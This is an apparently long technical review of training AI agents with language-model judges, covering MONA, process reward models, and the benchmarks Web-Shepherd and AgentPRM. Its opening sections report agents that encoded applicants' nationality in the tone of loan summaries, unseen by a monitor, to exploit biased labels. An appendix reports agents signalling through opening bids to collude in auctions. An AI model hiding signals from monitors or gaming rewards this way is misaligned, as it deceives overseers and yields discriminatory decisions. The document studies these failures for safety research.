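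The ordinary agents had hidden the information in the tone of their summaries. One application came from a 38-year-old teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the teacher was Welsh, but warned of very little disposable income when the teacher was English. Late in training, the agent also made some summaries more negative by pointing out that the application lacked a credit history.

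A judge that rates one summary at a time is unlikely to catch this pattern, because concern about a narrow margin is reasonable in a loan assessment. The pattern appears only when someone compares summaries of similar applicants from the two nations.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether this was a multi-step hack by giving the summaries to a frozen Flash model and comparing its decisions with the agent's own. Early in ordinary training, the agent did only slightly better than the frozen model, so the tone of its summaries was influencing any reader. The agent's advantage grew later, which suggests that it was learning to read its own signals. MONA agents also had a large advantage, about half of their reward, because they had learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries. The comparison therefore can't reveal a hidden signal without the nationality swap.

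### The sign flip

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for discussing nationality in its summary. The result hardly changed, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it.

Farquhar and colleagues think the likely reason is that Flash avoided mentioning an applicant's nationality even before this training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent tries. If almost every summary gets a rating of 0, the judge's score is the same for almost all of them, and multiplying it by 1 or −1 makes no difference.

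This changes what we can learn about judges from the loan experiment. The agent hid its use of nationality when the monitor's penalty had become a reward, so the penalty did not drive the hiding. The monitor also contributed little to the MONA agent's good behavior. Its ratings stayed near 0 throughout, so the agent had almost no reward to learn from in the first step. The summaries stayed neutral mainly because that step received no credit from the loan decision.

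The MONA agent made good decisions from its summaries even though nobody had rewarded it for writing useful ones. Lindner thought this was because the task was easy to summarize. Each application contained perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything that seemed relevant. He expected worse performance with long applications and short summaries. The obvious remedy would be a judge that also checked whether the summary contained the information needed for a decision. The team had expected to need such a judge and was surprised that they didn't.

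Filan also suggested that a summary might carry accidental traces of nationality, and MONA does reward the agent for picking up on them in the second step. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak for the agent to learn this, but said that stronger optimization might produce it. The MONA agents' clean result may therefore depend partly on how hard the researchers trained them.

### What the judges actually rated

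The coding judge rated whether tests were valid and correct, and the loan monitor rated whether a summary broke a rule. Both scored the first step before the second had happened, so they met MONA's condition on context. But neither judge had to forecast anything, and neither answered the value question or the progress question.

Farquhar and colleagues count these scores as approval because good tests and unbiased summaries affect the final goal only indirectly. Elsewhere they describe them as an overseer's predictions of how useful an action will be, but the printed prompts don't support that description. Filan suggested in the interview that separate approval "in some sense didn't exist" in the language-model experiments, and Lindner answered that the rewards were "already forward-looking".

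Lindner has a point, but the people who wrote the rubrics supplied the foresight. They knew that code would follow the tests and that correct tests would help, so they could reduce the forecast to a checklist. This works when every attempt has the same two steps. But an agent in a simulated kitchen might open a microwave at step 3 or step 20, with or without a good reason. Nobody can write a checklist for each situation in advance, so the judge would have to do the forecasting itself.

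The two experiments therefore give good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes a particular kind of hacking, but very little about whether a language model has useful foresight. Farquhar and colleagues did test approval based on actual value estimates, with varying amounts of noise, but only in a small gridworld without language models.

### Approval from a frozen decision-maker

Another loan experiment replaced the monitor with something closer to a measurement of value. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model used it to make the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, since the agent's own later decision didn't affect the reward for writing the summary.

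This seems a sensible way to find out whether a summary is useful without asking a judge for an opinion. It also prevents the agent from being rewarded for cooperating with its later self, but the agent could still cooperate with the frozen model. The agent soon learned to write more favorable summaries for Welsh applicants. The frozen model then accepted those applicants more often, and the agent was rewarded for this because the labels were biased. The nationality swap confirmed that nationality was again affecting decisions.

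The scheme didn't require the frozen model to have any information about it. A discouraging summary makes almost any reader more likely to reject an applicant, so the agent only had to learn which applicants to discourage. An overseer judging whether the summary seemed helpful would not have had access to the biased labels.

### Six ways to construct approval

The full list of approval sources from Farquhar and colleagues has six entries, running roughly from safest to least safe.

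| Source of approval | How the overseer gets a score | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer's own plan | Imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the step would help | The agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicted action value | Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Stronger predictor | Delegates the forecast, for example to a prediction market or research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
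| Simulated outcome, overseer acting | Finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and uses the reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Simulated outcome, agent acting | Has the agent finish in a simulator and scores the consequences | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Recreated reinforcement learning | Lets the attempt finish for real and calculates credit from its rewards | The method is equivalent to ordinary training |

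In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that favorable summaries are associated with Welsh applicants and bid up the price of those summaries. The frozen-model experiment belongs in the fourth row, with the frozen model as the overseer. It completed a hack unintentionally.

Letting the agent act in a simulator still has one advantage over ordinary training, which is that the agent can't learn to exploit features of the real environment that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues consider this approach better than nothing, but it loses most of MONA's benefit.

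A language-model judge fits naturally under predicted action value. But it could move into the third row, with no change to its prompt, if it became better at forecasting than the people who rely on it. Asking the judge to explain its score might then reveal a hack, if the explanation was faithful.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to compare these six options in a realistic setting. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* addresses part of that question with learned approval, but its agent moves boxes around a grid and isn't a language model.

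### The missing experiment on longer tasks

A limited search found no later experiment that trained a language-model agent on longer tasks using MONA with foresight approval from a language-model judge. One may exist, but the only published evidence for this combination seems to be the two-step experiments from 2025.

Lindner told Filan that the MONA project began with much more complex coding and multi-agent tasks than it ended up using. The agents of the time rarely tried sensible strategies on those tasks, so reinforcement learning had little good behavior to reinforce. He thought such experiments would already be much easier by mid-2025.

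An appendix describes one of the team's attempts with longer episodes, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, and some used their opening bids to signal how much they could afford, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. But the agents eventually returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. The rewards came from the auctions, with no judge involved.

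Ordinary chatbot training also resembles approval training. Lindner described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses, as "kind of MONA already", because developers usually optimize one response at a time. But training on single responses doesn't test whether a judge can guide an agent through a long task.

The closest experiment with longer tasks is by Liu and colleagues, whose foresight judge scored up to 30 actions per attempt. Agents trained on hindsight scores performed better, so Liu and colleagues recommend using language-model judges after an episode ends and consider them less suited to screening actions as they happen.

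Their setup could still test MONA with one main change. The judge would score each action from the history alone, as it already does in two of their conditions, and the reward for completing the task would count only toward the final action. A household task would then show whether an agent can learn to heat the mug when the only reward for doing so comes from the judge's forecast. Testing the safety claim would also require an environment where the agent could tamper with something, such as a thermometer that determines the reward.

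## Judges made by prompting

All the experiments described so far used an existing model as the judge, without further training, and explained the task to it in a prompt. Such a judge needs no labelled examples, and a developer can change it by editing the prompt, so it is the natural first thing to try.

### The parts of a prompt

A judging prompt contains the goal, the history, the action to score, the criteria, a scale and an output format. For an agent that books restaurants, it might look like this:

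Suppose an agent has to book a table for four on Friday at 7 p.m. at a restaurant with step-free access. It has searched for nearby restaurants and opened the page of Trattoria Verde, which shows a free table at that time and has two links, "Reserve" and "Getting here". A prompt for the judge can give this goal and history, then ask whether clicking "Getting here" makes a useful contribution toward the goal. The prompt explains that finding out something the goal depends on is useful, but repeating a search or committing to a booking that may not meet the goal is not. It asks for only a JSON object of the form {"score": p}, where p is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is yes.

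The answer should be close to 1 because the agent doesn't yet know whether the restaurant has step-free access. Clicking "Reserve" would look more like progress, but that appearance is misleading, as in the cold mug example.

The prompt has to include the complete goal, because if it left out the need for step-free access, the judge would be right to prefer "Reserve". The history stops before the click, so the judge evaluates the action in foresight, without seeing its result. A hindsight prompt shows many actions at once, so Liu and colleagues number them, tell the judge to evaluate only one, and explain that the next observation shows that action's result.

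Specifying a scale and an output format lets a program read the judge's answer. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and shows a sample output with the value 50. A sample value could conceivably bias scores toward it, so the example above uses a letter instead of a number.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric describes in words what each score means. Without one, a judge may give 0.7 to a good step and later give the same score to a harmless one. A rubric for agent steps might give 0 to an action that changes nothing, 1 to one that finds necessary information, and 2 to one that meets a requirement.

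Rubrics are fairly hard for models to apply. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV and two open models on 37 datasets, and rubric scoring was among the weak points of all three. The models were rating texts such as summaries, not agent steps. A rubric also rewards only what its writer thought of. For example, the MONA coding rubric would have given full marks to ten identical tests.

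A checklist replaces one broad judgment with several narrow yes-or-no questions, so the judge is less likely to overlook a requirement. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested this on finished answers with 14 decision models, the same type of model as JEV. Each model answered six general questions, on matters such as correctness and completeness, plus three to six questions that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for the specific prompt. The checklist mostly helped the weaker models. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, Clef rose from 64.0% to 81.1%, while DReX-Max, the strongest model overall, fell from 88.3% to 87.8%.

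A natural checklist for judging an agent is a list of subgoals. Shen and colleagues built StateFactory around this idea. A language model turns the goal and the observations into lists of objects and their attributes, such as a potato's temperature and location. A much smaller model then measures how closely the two lists match. These scores tracked progress with 8% less error than the best prompted judge they tested.

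StateFactory instructs the language model not to add prerequisites it has inferred. For the goal of putting a hot potato on the dining table, the list of requirements therefore includes the heat and the table but not the microwave, so walking to the microwave should receive little or no reward. A longer list could include the walk, but whoever writes the list would have to work out in advance that the walk is needed.

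Writing that list once, at the start of an episode, may still be easier than forecasting at every step. Liu and colleagues suggest splitting goals into ordered subgoals for models that choose actions. A foresight judge could use the same subgoals to assess whether each step helps with the current one. That seems promising for the cold-mug error, but Liu and colleagues didn't try it.

### Several verdicts and several judges

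A general model that samples its answers at random may score the same step 0.4 one time and 0.7 the next. Averaging several scores reduces this variation, but it can't remove an error that recurs in every sample, such as overrating the step of putting the cold mug away.

Averaging repeated judgments also helps little if the judge hardly varies. In *Typed Decision Models*, a review of 28 early papers on decision models, Tang and Zheng (2026) report one check in which JEV changed only 4 of 510 labels on an identical repeat. Shen and colleagues set the randomness of their prompted judges close to zero, so repeats would have added almost nothing either.

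A panel of different models can correct errors that only one of them makes. Suppose three judges are each right about 80% of steps and make their errors independently. A majority vote is then right about 90% of the time, since 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If all three make the same errors, the vote is right about 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real judges seem to share many of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two decision models with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On every set of items with an ordered scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with the correct labels. When choosing actions, all six models in Liu and colleagues' study tended to go for the easier subgoal first. Three of the six derive from the same Qwen model. A vote among the six might well approve the cold mug in the earlier example.

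In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a third decides. One might argue that putting the mug in the cabinet meets half of the goal, and the other might reply that the mug is cold and the goal asks for a heated one. The judge then only has to check a specific claim against the history, which is easier than noticing the problem unaided. Debate can work well for facts already in the history, but it is less clear how a judge would settle a dispute about the future, such as whether this agent will come back for the mug and heat it. Debate also doesn't help if neither debater notices that the mug has to be heated first.

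### Decision models

TypeSafe AI released JEV in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). OpenAI's GPT Decisions and Perplexity's Decider v1.2 offer the same kind of service. A developer sends the model text or data, called the state, and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of answers. The model returns a probability for each answer and writes no text.

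Deußer and colleagues describe the three main types of question that JEV accepts. A Choice selects from up to 255 options, a Score places the state on a rubric with 2 to 10 levels, and a Noul gives the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. JEV answers each question independently, so a developer can put a whole checklist into one request.

Unlike a decision model, a general model told to answer in a fixed format writes its score as text, such as "0.7", and that number may not match the probabilities the model computes internally. It can also break the format. But developers can get much of what a decision model offers by reading the probabilities that a general model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, a method that a later section covers.

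The remaining difference is training. TypeSafe aims to train JEV so that about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. The company describes JEV as "neither small nor an LLM" but keeps its architecture and training data private, so outsiders can't check. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) explains that Decider is Qwen3.8-27B with its text output replaced by a decision head, an output layer for probabilities. OpenAI built GPT Decisions on GPT-6 Luna and hasn't disclosed how. Although their makers trained them for the job, these models belong with prompted judges because a developer who uses one changes only the question and the context.

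In Liu and colleagues' hindsight tests, much of the specially trained Decider's advantage over Qwen was available without the special training. Decider missed fewer of the actions that achieved a subgoal than Qwen did when Qwen wrote its scores as text, but reading Qwen's yes-or-no probabilities instead closed more than half of that gap, lowering Qwen's miss rate to 41.8%. With this method, Qwen also did better than Decider on useless actions, of which Decider missed 57.1%.

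Tang and Zheng reached a similar view from the early papers, in which the typed output had shown no accuracy advantage of its own. In one study they review, a dedicated decision head was no more accurate than ordinary word probabilities with the same base model, data and training budget. Their review covers only the first nine days after JEV's release.

### Reasoning before the score

A general model can write out an analysis before answering, whereas decision models answer immediately. A developer can turn the analysis on or off without changing the question, the context or the scale.

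Shen and colleagues tested this on 2,454 trajectories from five text environments. At each step, the judge read everything up to and including the latest observation and rated the agent's progress. Half of the trajectories came from experts or human demonstrators, and the correct score for each step was the share of the expert's path completed so far. In a six-step attempt to put a hot potato on the dining table, for example, reaching the microwave at step 3 scores 0.50 and heating the potato scores 0.67. The other half came from an agent acting at random, and the correct scores were 0 in the published example.

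The measure of error is the EPIC distance, which here comes to

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones. D is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.71 for none. Raising the score steadily with every step, whatever the agent does, gives 0.540.

| Environment | Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Qwen3-14B, reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, medium effort |
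| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.395 | 0.370 | 0.368 | 0.366 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.542 | 0.371 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| WebShop | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.376 | 0.374 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| TextWorld | 0.316 | 0.211 | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| Overall | 0.424 | 0.349 | 0.324 | 0.322 |

Reasoning reduced Qwen's overall error by 18%. The improvement was large in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and in the text adventures of TextWorld, and smallest in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium made almost no difference, but the model already reasons at low effort, so this doesn't show how it would perform without reasoning.

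In the Qwen comparison, some of the gain may come from the prompts' wording, because the prompt without reasoning tells the judge to rely on intuition, while the other asks for a strict review of the history.

Shen and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and found that the models kept track of the current situation and restated the goal. This helps a judge assess how far the agent has come. It is weaker evidence of foresight, because the judge had already seen the response to the step and didn't have to predict where the step would lead.

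Reasoning can help more when the judge evaluates finished answers. Subramanian ran GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct one of two answers, and reasoning raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1%. When it had to pick a correct answer out of 16, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 91.2%. On LLMBar the gain was only 1.8 points, from 87.8% to 89.6%. The small Qwen3.5-4B gained much more, rising from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench and from 67.3% to 84.7% on LLMBar, although its reasoning version was tested on each pair in only one order.

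One explanation that fits these results is that reasoning helps when the judge can work out missing information from its input, such as the solution to a problem or the present location of a potato, but adds little when the answer is obvious without it.

To predict an action's long-term value, a judge needs two kinds of information that it isn't given. The first is how the steps of the task depend on each other, for instance that a mug has to be hot before it goes into the cabinet. A judge could plausibly work this out by reasoning. The second is what this particular agent will do next, which a judge can't fully infer from the history, however much it reasons.

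Turning on a foresight judge's reasoning would test whether it improves the judgments. Liu and colleagues turned it off for all their general models, and the decision models have no reasoning mode, so all their foresight scores come from judges that answered without reasoning first. A judge that reasoned might have noticed that the mug was cold. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) suggests that reasoning may help with decisions inside agent loops, where a reasoning model was right 88.4% of the time, JEV 76.3% and OpenAI's decision model 70.6%. But the reasoning model was a different model, so reasoning may account for only part of the gap.

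### When checking is as hard as doing

Using a cheap model as a judge assumes that the model can judge steps in a task it couldn't complete. The usual argument for this is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. For example, anyone can check a finished sudoku grid in a minute, even if solving it took an hour.

A second argument is that errors do less harm in judging than in acting. If one mistake is enough to cause failure, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time completes a task with 12 critical steps in only 28% of attempts (0.9¹²). A judge that is right about 90% of steps still gives mostly good training signals, and its random errors tend to cancel over many attempts.

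Hindsight results support both arguments, since the agent trained on JEV's hindsight scores and on outcomes came to far outperform JEV. Shen and colleagues found something similar without any training. Using StateFactory's scores to rank an agent's leading candidate actions raised the agent's success rate in ALFWorld from 34.3% to 56.0%.

ALFWorld lists the valid actions at every step, so a judge that could correctly forecast the agent's chance of success after each one could do the task at least as well as the agent by always taking the action with the highest score. Accurate foresight over a short list of actions therefore can't be easier than acting. If a model does worse than the agent when it follows its own scores, some of those scores must be wrong. The argument that checking is easier than doing still applies when the hard part is thinking of the options, as with the research proposals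 that Lindner could recognize but not invent.

This matters more as training goes on. An untrained agent may know less than the judge, but an agent that completes 80% of its tasks has overtaken a judge that completes 43%. (JEV chose its actions by answering a multiple-choice question instead of scoring each one, so the comparison is only approximate.)

The errors also occur where the model lacks the skill a task requires. The cold mug is one example, and Deußer and colleagues found another in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. JEV almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole, and Qwen3.8-27B failed in the same way. In Blackjack, by contrast, JEV chose the best action in 90% of decisions. The researchers tested the models only as players, but a judge that never takes a detour itself will probably mark down an agent for taking one.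 Such errors don't cancel out over many attempts, because they are all in the same direction.

Checking a finished answer can require the same skill as producing one. Kev-4B, a small decision model, picked the correct answer in 66.6% of JudgeBench pairs, where guessing gives 50%. When Subramanian gave it a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, its accuracy rose to 88.0%. The model could compare answers with a reference but couldn't produce a good enough reference itself.

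When a judge scores an agent's steps, a developer could give it a plan known to work as a reference, but the judge might then penalize a good step that isn't in the plan. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, adding a reference answer lowered JEV's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, perhaps because a good response on that benchmark needn't resemble the reference.

Liu and colleagues advise developers to choose a judge by testing it on recorded trajectories rather than by how well it acts. In their results, the two abilities were somewhat related even when judging was done in hindsight. Among the five models with published miss rates, Decider was the best at both acting and finding the actions that achieved a subgoal, and GPT-6 Luna was the worst at both, but GPT Decisions came second at acting and fourth at judging. Their advice seems right for a hindsight judge.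 For a judge that uses foresight, a developer should also have it attempt the tasks, because its forecasts most need checking on the types of task it fails.

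## Judges fine-tuned to score steps

A prompted judge tends to misjudge the steps that the same model would get wrong as an agent. A developer with examples of good and bad steps can try to correct this by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training until its scores match the examples. The result is a process reward model, a judge specialized in intermediate steps. (An outcome reward model scores only the finished attempt.)

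### From labels to scores

Each training example consists of a goal, the history, an action and a label. The label determines which question the judge learns to answer, just as the wording of a prompt determines which question a prompted judge answers. For mathematical reasoning, the label usually marks whether the step is correct. That works less well for agents, because a click on the wrong link isn't simply incorrect if the agent can undo it with the back button. For agents, the label is more often an estimated value, or a record that one action was better than another in the same situation.

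Many process reward models replace the language model's text output with a layer that returns one number. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe three common losses, the quantities that training tries to make small. For a score r and a label y between 0 and 1, they are

squared error = (r − y)²

cross-entropy = −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

pairwise loss = −log σ(f(u) − f(v))

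In the pairwise loss, f is the judge's raw score, u is the better step, v is the worse one, and the function σ turns any number into a probability.

Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest when the score equals the average label for comparable steps, so a judge can learn probabilities from labels that are each either 0 or 1. If 60% of comparable walks to the microwave have the label 1, the best score for those walks is 0.6. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. A judge trained with this loss can therefore learn which step is better without learning how likely the task is to succeed.

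### People, stronger models and continuations

People can label steps directly. For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of mathematical solutions. Such labels are accurate but expensive. For agents, a person can instead demonstrate the task, and the developer treats each demonstrated action as the right one.

A stronger language model can label steps much more cheaply. *SCI-PRM* (2026) trains a judge for scientific problem solving on automatic true-or-false verdicts about each step. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts to train a judge with 8 billion parameters, although that judge rates whole attempts. However, the smaller model also learns the larger one's mistakes. If the larger model labels putting a cold mug in the cabinet as a good step, the smaller one will learn to do the same.

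The third method measures value by experiment. The developer restores the environment to the moment after the step, has the agent continue the task several times from there, and uses the share of successes as the label. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the label is 0.75. The label estimates the action value for this particular agent.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error is

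√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/8) ≈ 0.15

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.93. In the earlier mug example, heading for the microwave had a value of 0.6 and putting the cold mug down had a value of 0.4. With eight continuations for each, the standard error of the difference would be 0.24, which is larger than the difference itself. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

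Random errors in the labels tend to average out because the judge learns from thousands of steps, but systematic errors don't. Some researchers introduce a systematic error by labeling a step 1 if any continuation succeeds, so a step with 6 successes out of 8 gets a 1 instead of 0.75. With 16 continuations, a step that leaves a 10% chance of success still gets a 1 about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and both mug actions would almost always get a 1. A judge trained on these labels can learn to recognize dead ends, but it will be poor at choosing between two steps that could both still lead to success.

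A judge trained on such continuations can score new steps without seeing what follows them. But if some continuations succeeded by dipping the thermometer in coffee, the judge will learn to score that step highly. Its approval therefore reflects the outcomes of earlier attempts, which weakens the protection that MONA gets from foresight.

### AgentPRM

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained a judge on two quantities that they call promise and progress. Promise is the action value, the chance of success after the step. Progress is the advantage. In their setting, an action's effect is predictable and no reward arrives before the end, so the value of a situation equals the action value of the step that led to it. Progress is then the difference between consecutive action values:

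A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The judge gives one score, M, for promise. Subtracting the previous step's score gives its estimate of progress. With Q̂ for the label, the loss for a step is

½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

where β sets the weight of progress and was 1 in the experiments.

The second term changes which errors matter most, though it adds no new information, since a judge with perfect promise scores would also have perfect progress scores. Suppose the labels are 0.5 for reaching the side table and 0.6 for then heading to the microwave. One judge gives 0.7 and 0.8, which is too optimistic but shows the improvement. Another gives 0.6 and 0.5, which is closer on both steps but shows a decline. On the first term alone, the second judge has the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.04. With both terms, the first judge has the lower loss, 0.04 against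 0.05.

To train the judge, Xi and colleagues collected 16 complete attempts at each task and ran no extra continuations. They used temporal-difference estimation, which builds a step's label from the final outcome and the judge's own current predictions for the steps in between. With their settings and no discounting, the outcome has about 60% of the weight (0.95¹⁰) in the label for a step ten steps before the end, and the predictions have the rest. The labels therefore change as the judge learns.

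They tested the judge mainly by using it to guide a search. In the largest search, the agent kept eight partial attempts and proposed eight next actions for each, and the judge chose the best eight of the 64 results to continue. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on WebShop, BabyAI (a grid world), and TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items). Scores are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI's, which are average rewards.

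| Judge guiding the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (agent trained on expert examples) | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step judge, each step labelled with the attempt's outcome | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test set had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the 0.7-point lead over the other step judge on BabyAI could easily be chance. The 21.5-point lead on WebShop is too large to dismiss, but it shrank to 5 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

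Labelling by continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and gave a success rate of 70.5% in the same search. But the researchers applied the any-success rule to 16 continuations per step, so their result doesn't show that temporal-difference labels are better than labels based on the share of successes.

They also used AgentPRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning on BabyAI and TextCraft. The agent improved more steadily and ended with better results than with the other judges. This experiment is more relevant to approval than the search results, though it covers just one model and two simulated environments.

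### Web-Shepherd

Rewinding is easy in a text simulation but often impossible on a real website. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that buys eight non-refundable plane tickets in eight attempts. They built their judge for web agents from human demonstrations instead.

Trained annotators wrote tasks for 50 websites and carried them out. Project managers checked the data and discarded 15% of it, leaving 851 tasks with 9,473 human actions. Several language models then proposed alternative actions in the same situations. The researchers used rules to remove alternatives that were equally valid, such as typing into a search box without clicking it first, which left 30,960 rejected actions. Pairing each rejected action with the human one gives about 31,000 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues report 40,000, but that seems to be the sum of the human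 and rejected actions.

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals. For every proposed action, it then writes feedback and marks each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score is the average over the items of

P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)

For the restaurant booking, the checklist might be to find a free table, confirm step-free access, enter the party's details and complete the reservation. If the judge is certain that the first item is done, the second is in progress and the others are not done, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375. The score measures how much of the task is complete, not the probability that this agent will complete it.

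The researchers trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the feedback and verdicts word by word. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version with a pairwise loss on the same data. This version did worse, especially on WebArena, a set of simulated websites outside the training data. It also made little use of the checklist.

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench from 776 steps in 220 tasks to test judges. The judge scores five possible actions at each step, and only the action the human took counts as correct. Step accuracy is the percentage of steps where that action gets the highest score, and trajectory accuracy is the percentage of tasks where this happens at every step. The table gives results for text input with a reference checklist. The Mind2Web columns cover that dataset's cross-task test set.

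| Judge | Mind2Web, steps | Mind2Web, trajectories | WebArena, steps | WebArena, trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 40.1 | 5.0 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 46.5 | 7.5 | 53.6 | 15.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 80.3 | 55.0 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 82.4 | 57.5 | 95.7 | 85.0 |

The checklist alone raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on WebArena from 37.7% to 53.6%, so part of the method works without fine-tuning. The WebArena trajectory figures seem to come from only 20 tasks.

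A more serious concern is that the benchmark resembles the training data in ways unrelated to judging. In both, the correct actions come from people and the rejected ones from models, including GPT-4o-mini and the same Qwen model. For the training data, a language model also wrote the reasoning for each human action after seeing the screen that the action led to, which could make that reasoning look unusually well informed. A fine-tuned judge may have learned to recognize such signs of an action's source.

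The search results are more convincing, because all the candidate actions there came from the same agent. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-lite, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step and the judge picked one. The agent completed 23.6% of tasks without a judge, 24.2% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 34.5% with the larger Web-Shepherd. When GPT-4o was the agent, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered its success rate from 31.5% to 26.7%, while using Web-Shepherd raised it to 39.4%.

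Even after fine-tuning, one of the most common errors was misjudging an action's later effects. For example, the judge gave a low score to scrolling when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. Kim and colleagues did not use Web-Shepherd's scores for reinforcement learning, which they left for later work because of the computation it would require.

### Explicit, implicit and prompted judges

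Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared three ways of making a judge, all using the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.

The explicit judge learned from step values. To estimate these values, the researchers let an agent explore many branches of each task and averaged the outcomes that followed each situation. They then trained the judge to predict the averages, using squared error as the loss. Because the exploration favored promising branches, the averages may be somewhat higher than the agent's own chance of success.

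The implicit judge learned only from the final results of 16 attempts per task. Its score for a step is

β log(π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

where π_ref is the model before this training and π_θ is the model after it. An action scores highly if the training made it more likely. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses the same kind of ratio and reports that its scores predict whether an attempt will succeed better than existing process reward models or a prompted proprietary model do.

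Xia and colleagues compared two fine-tuned judges with a prompted judge that had no training. They had an agent make five attempts at each task and used each judge to choose one. They trained the fine-tuned judges on three environments and tested all three judges on nine.

| Method | Average score over nine environments |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, no judge | 52.7 |
| Best of five, explicit judge | 61.5 |
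| Best of five, implicit judge | 54.7 |
| Best of five, prompted judge | 52.1 |

So five attempts with a prompted judge did no better than a single attempt. An 8-billion-parameter model is a weak judge by current standards, and a larger one might have done much better. The explicit judge needed relatively little data to pull ahead, already reaching 57.6 with labels for about 4,000 situations.

The judge's input omitted the environment's response to the last action, and adding that response raised the average only from 61.5 to 62.0. More surprisingly, removing all observations and all of the agent's reasoning lowered the average only to 58.3. The judge could apparently distinguish good attempts from bad ones mostly by the list of actions. That works if successful attempts follow familiar patterns, but it may be less reliable when an agent finds a new way to do a task or to cheat at it.

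### Judges trained to reason

Web-Shepherd writes feedback before it scores, and some researchers train judges to write a longer argument. The judge usually starts by learning to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning can then reward it for reaching the right verdict, whatever argument it used. According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), researchers have studied such judges much less for agents than for other tasks.

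In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a web judge on Web-Shepherd's dataset. The judge reads the instruction, the current page, the history, and two possible actions with the agent's reasoning for each. It works out principles for the situation, then compares both actions against them and names the better one. In the restaurant task, a principle might be to check access before booking.

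In the first stage of training, OpenAI's o3 wrote such arguments and WebArbiter learned to reproduce them. In the second, WebArbiter wrote its own arguments and received a reward of +1 if it chose the correct action and −1 if it didn't. The researchers used GRPO for this stage, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. Their model page, *WebArbiter* (2026), lists 9,642 examples for the first stage and 18,921 pairs for the second.

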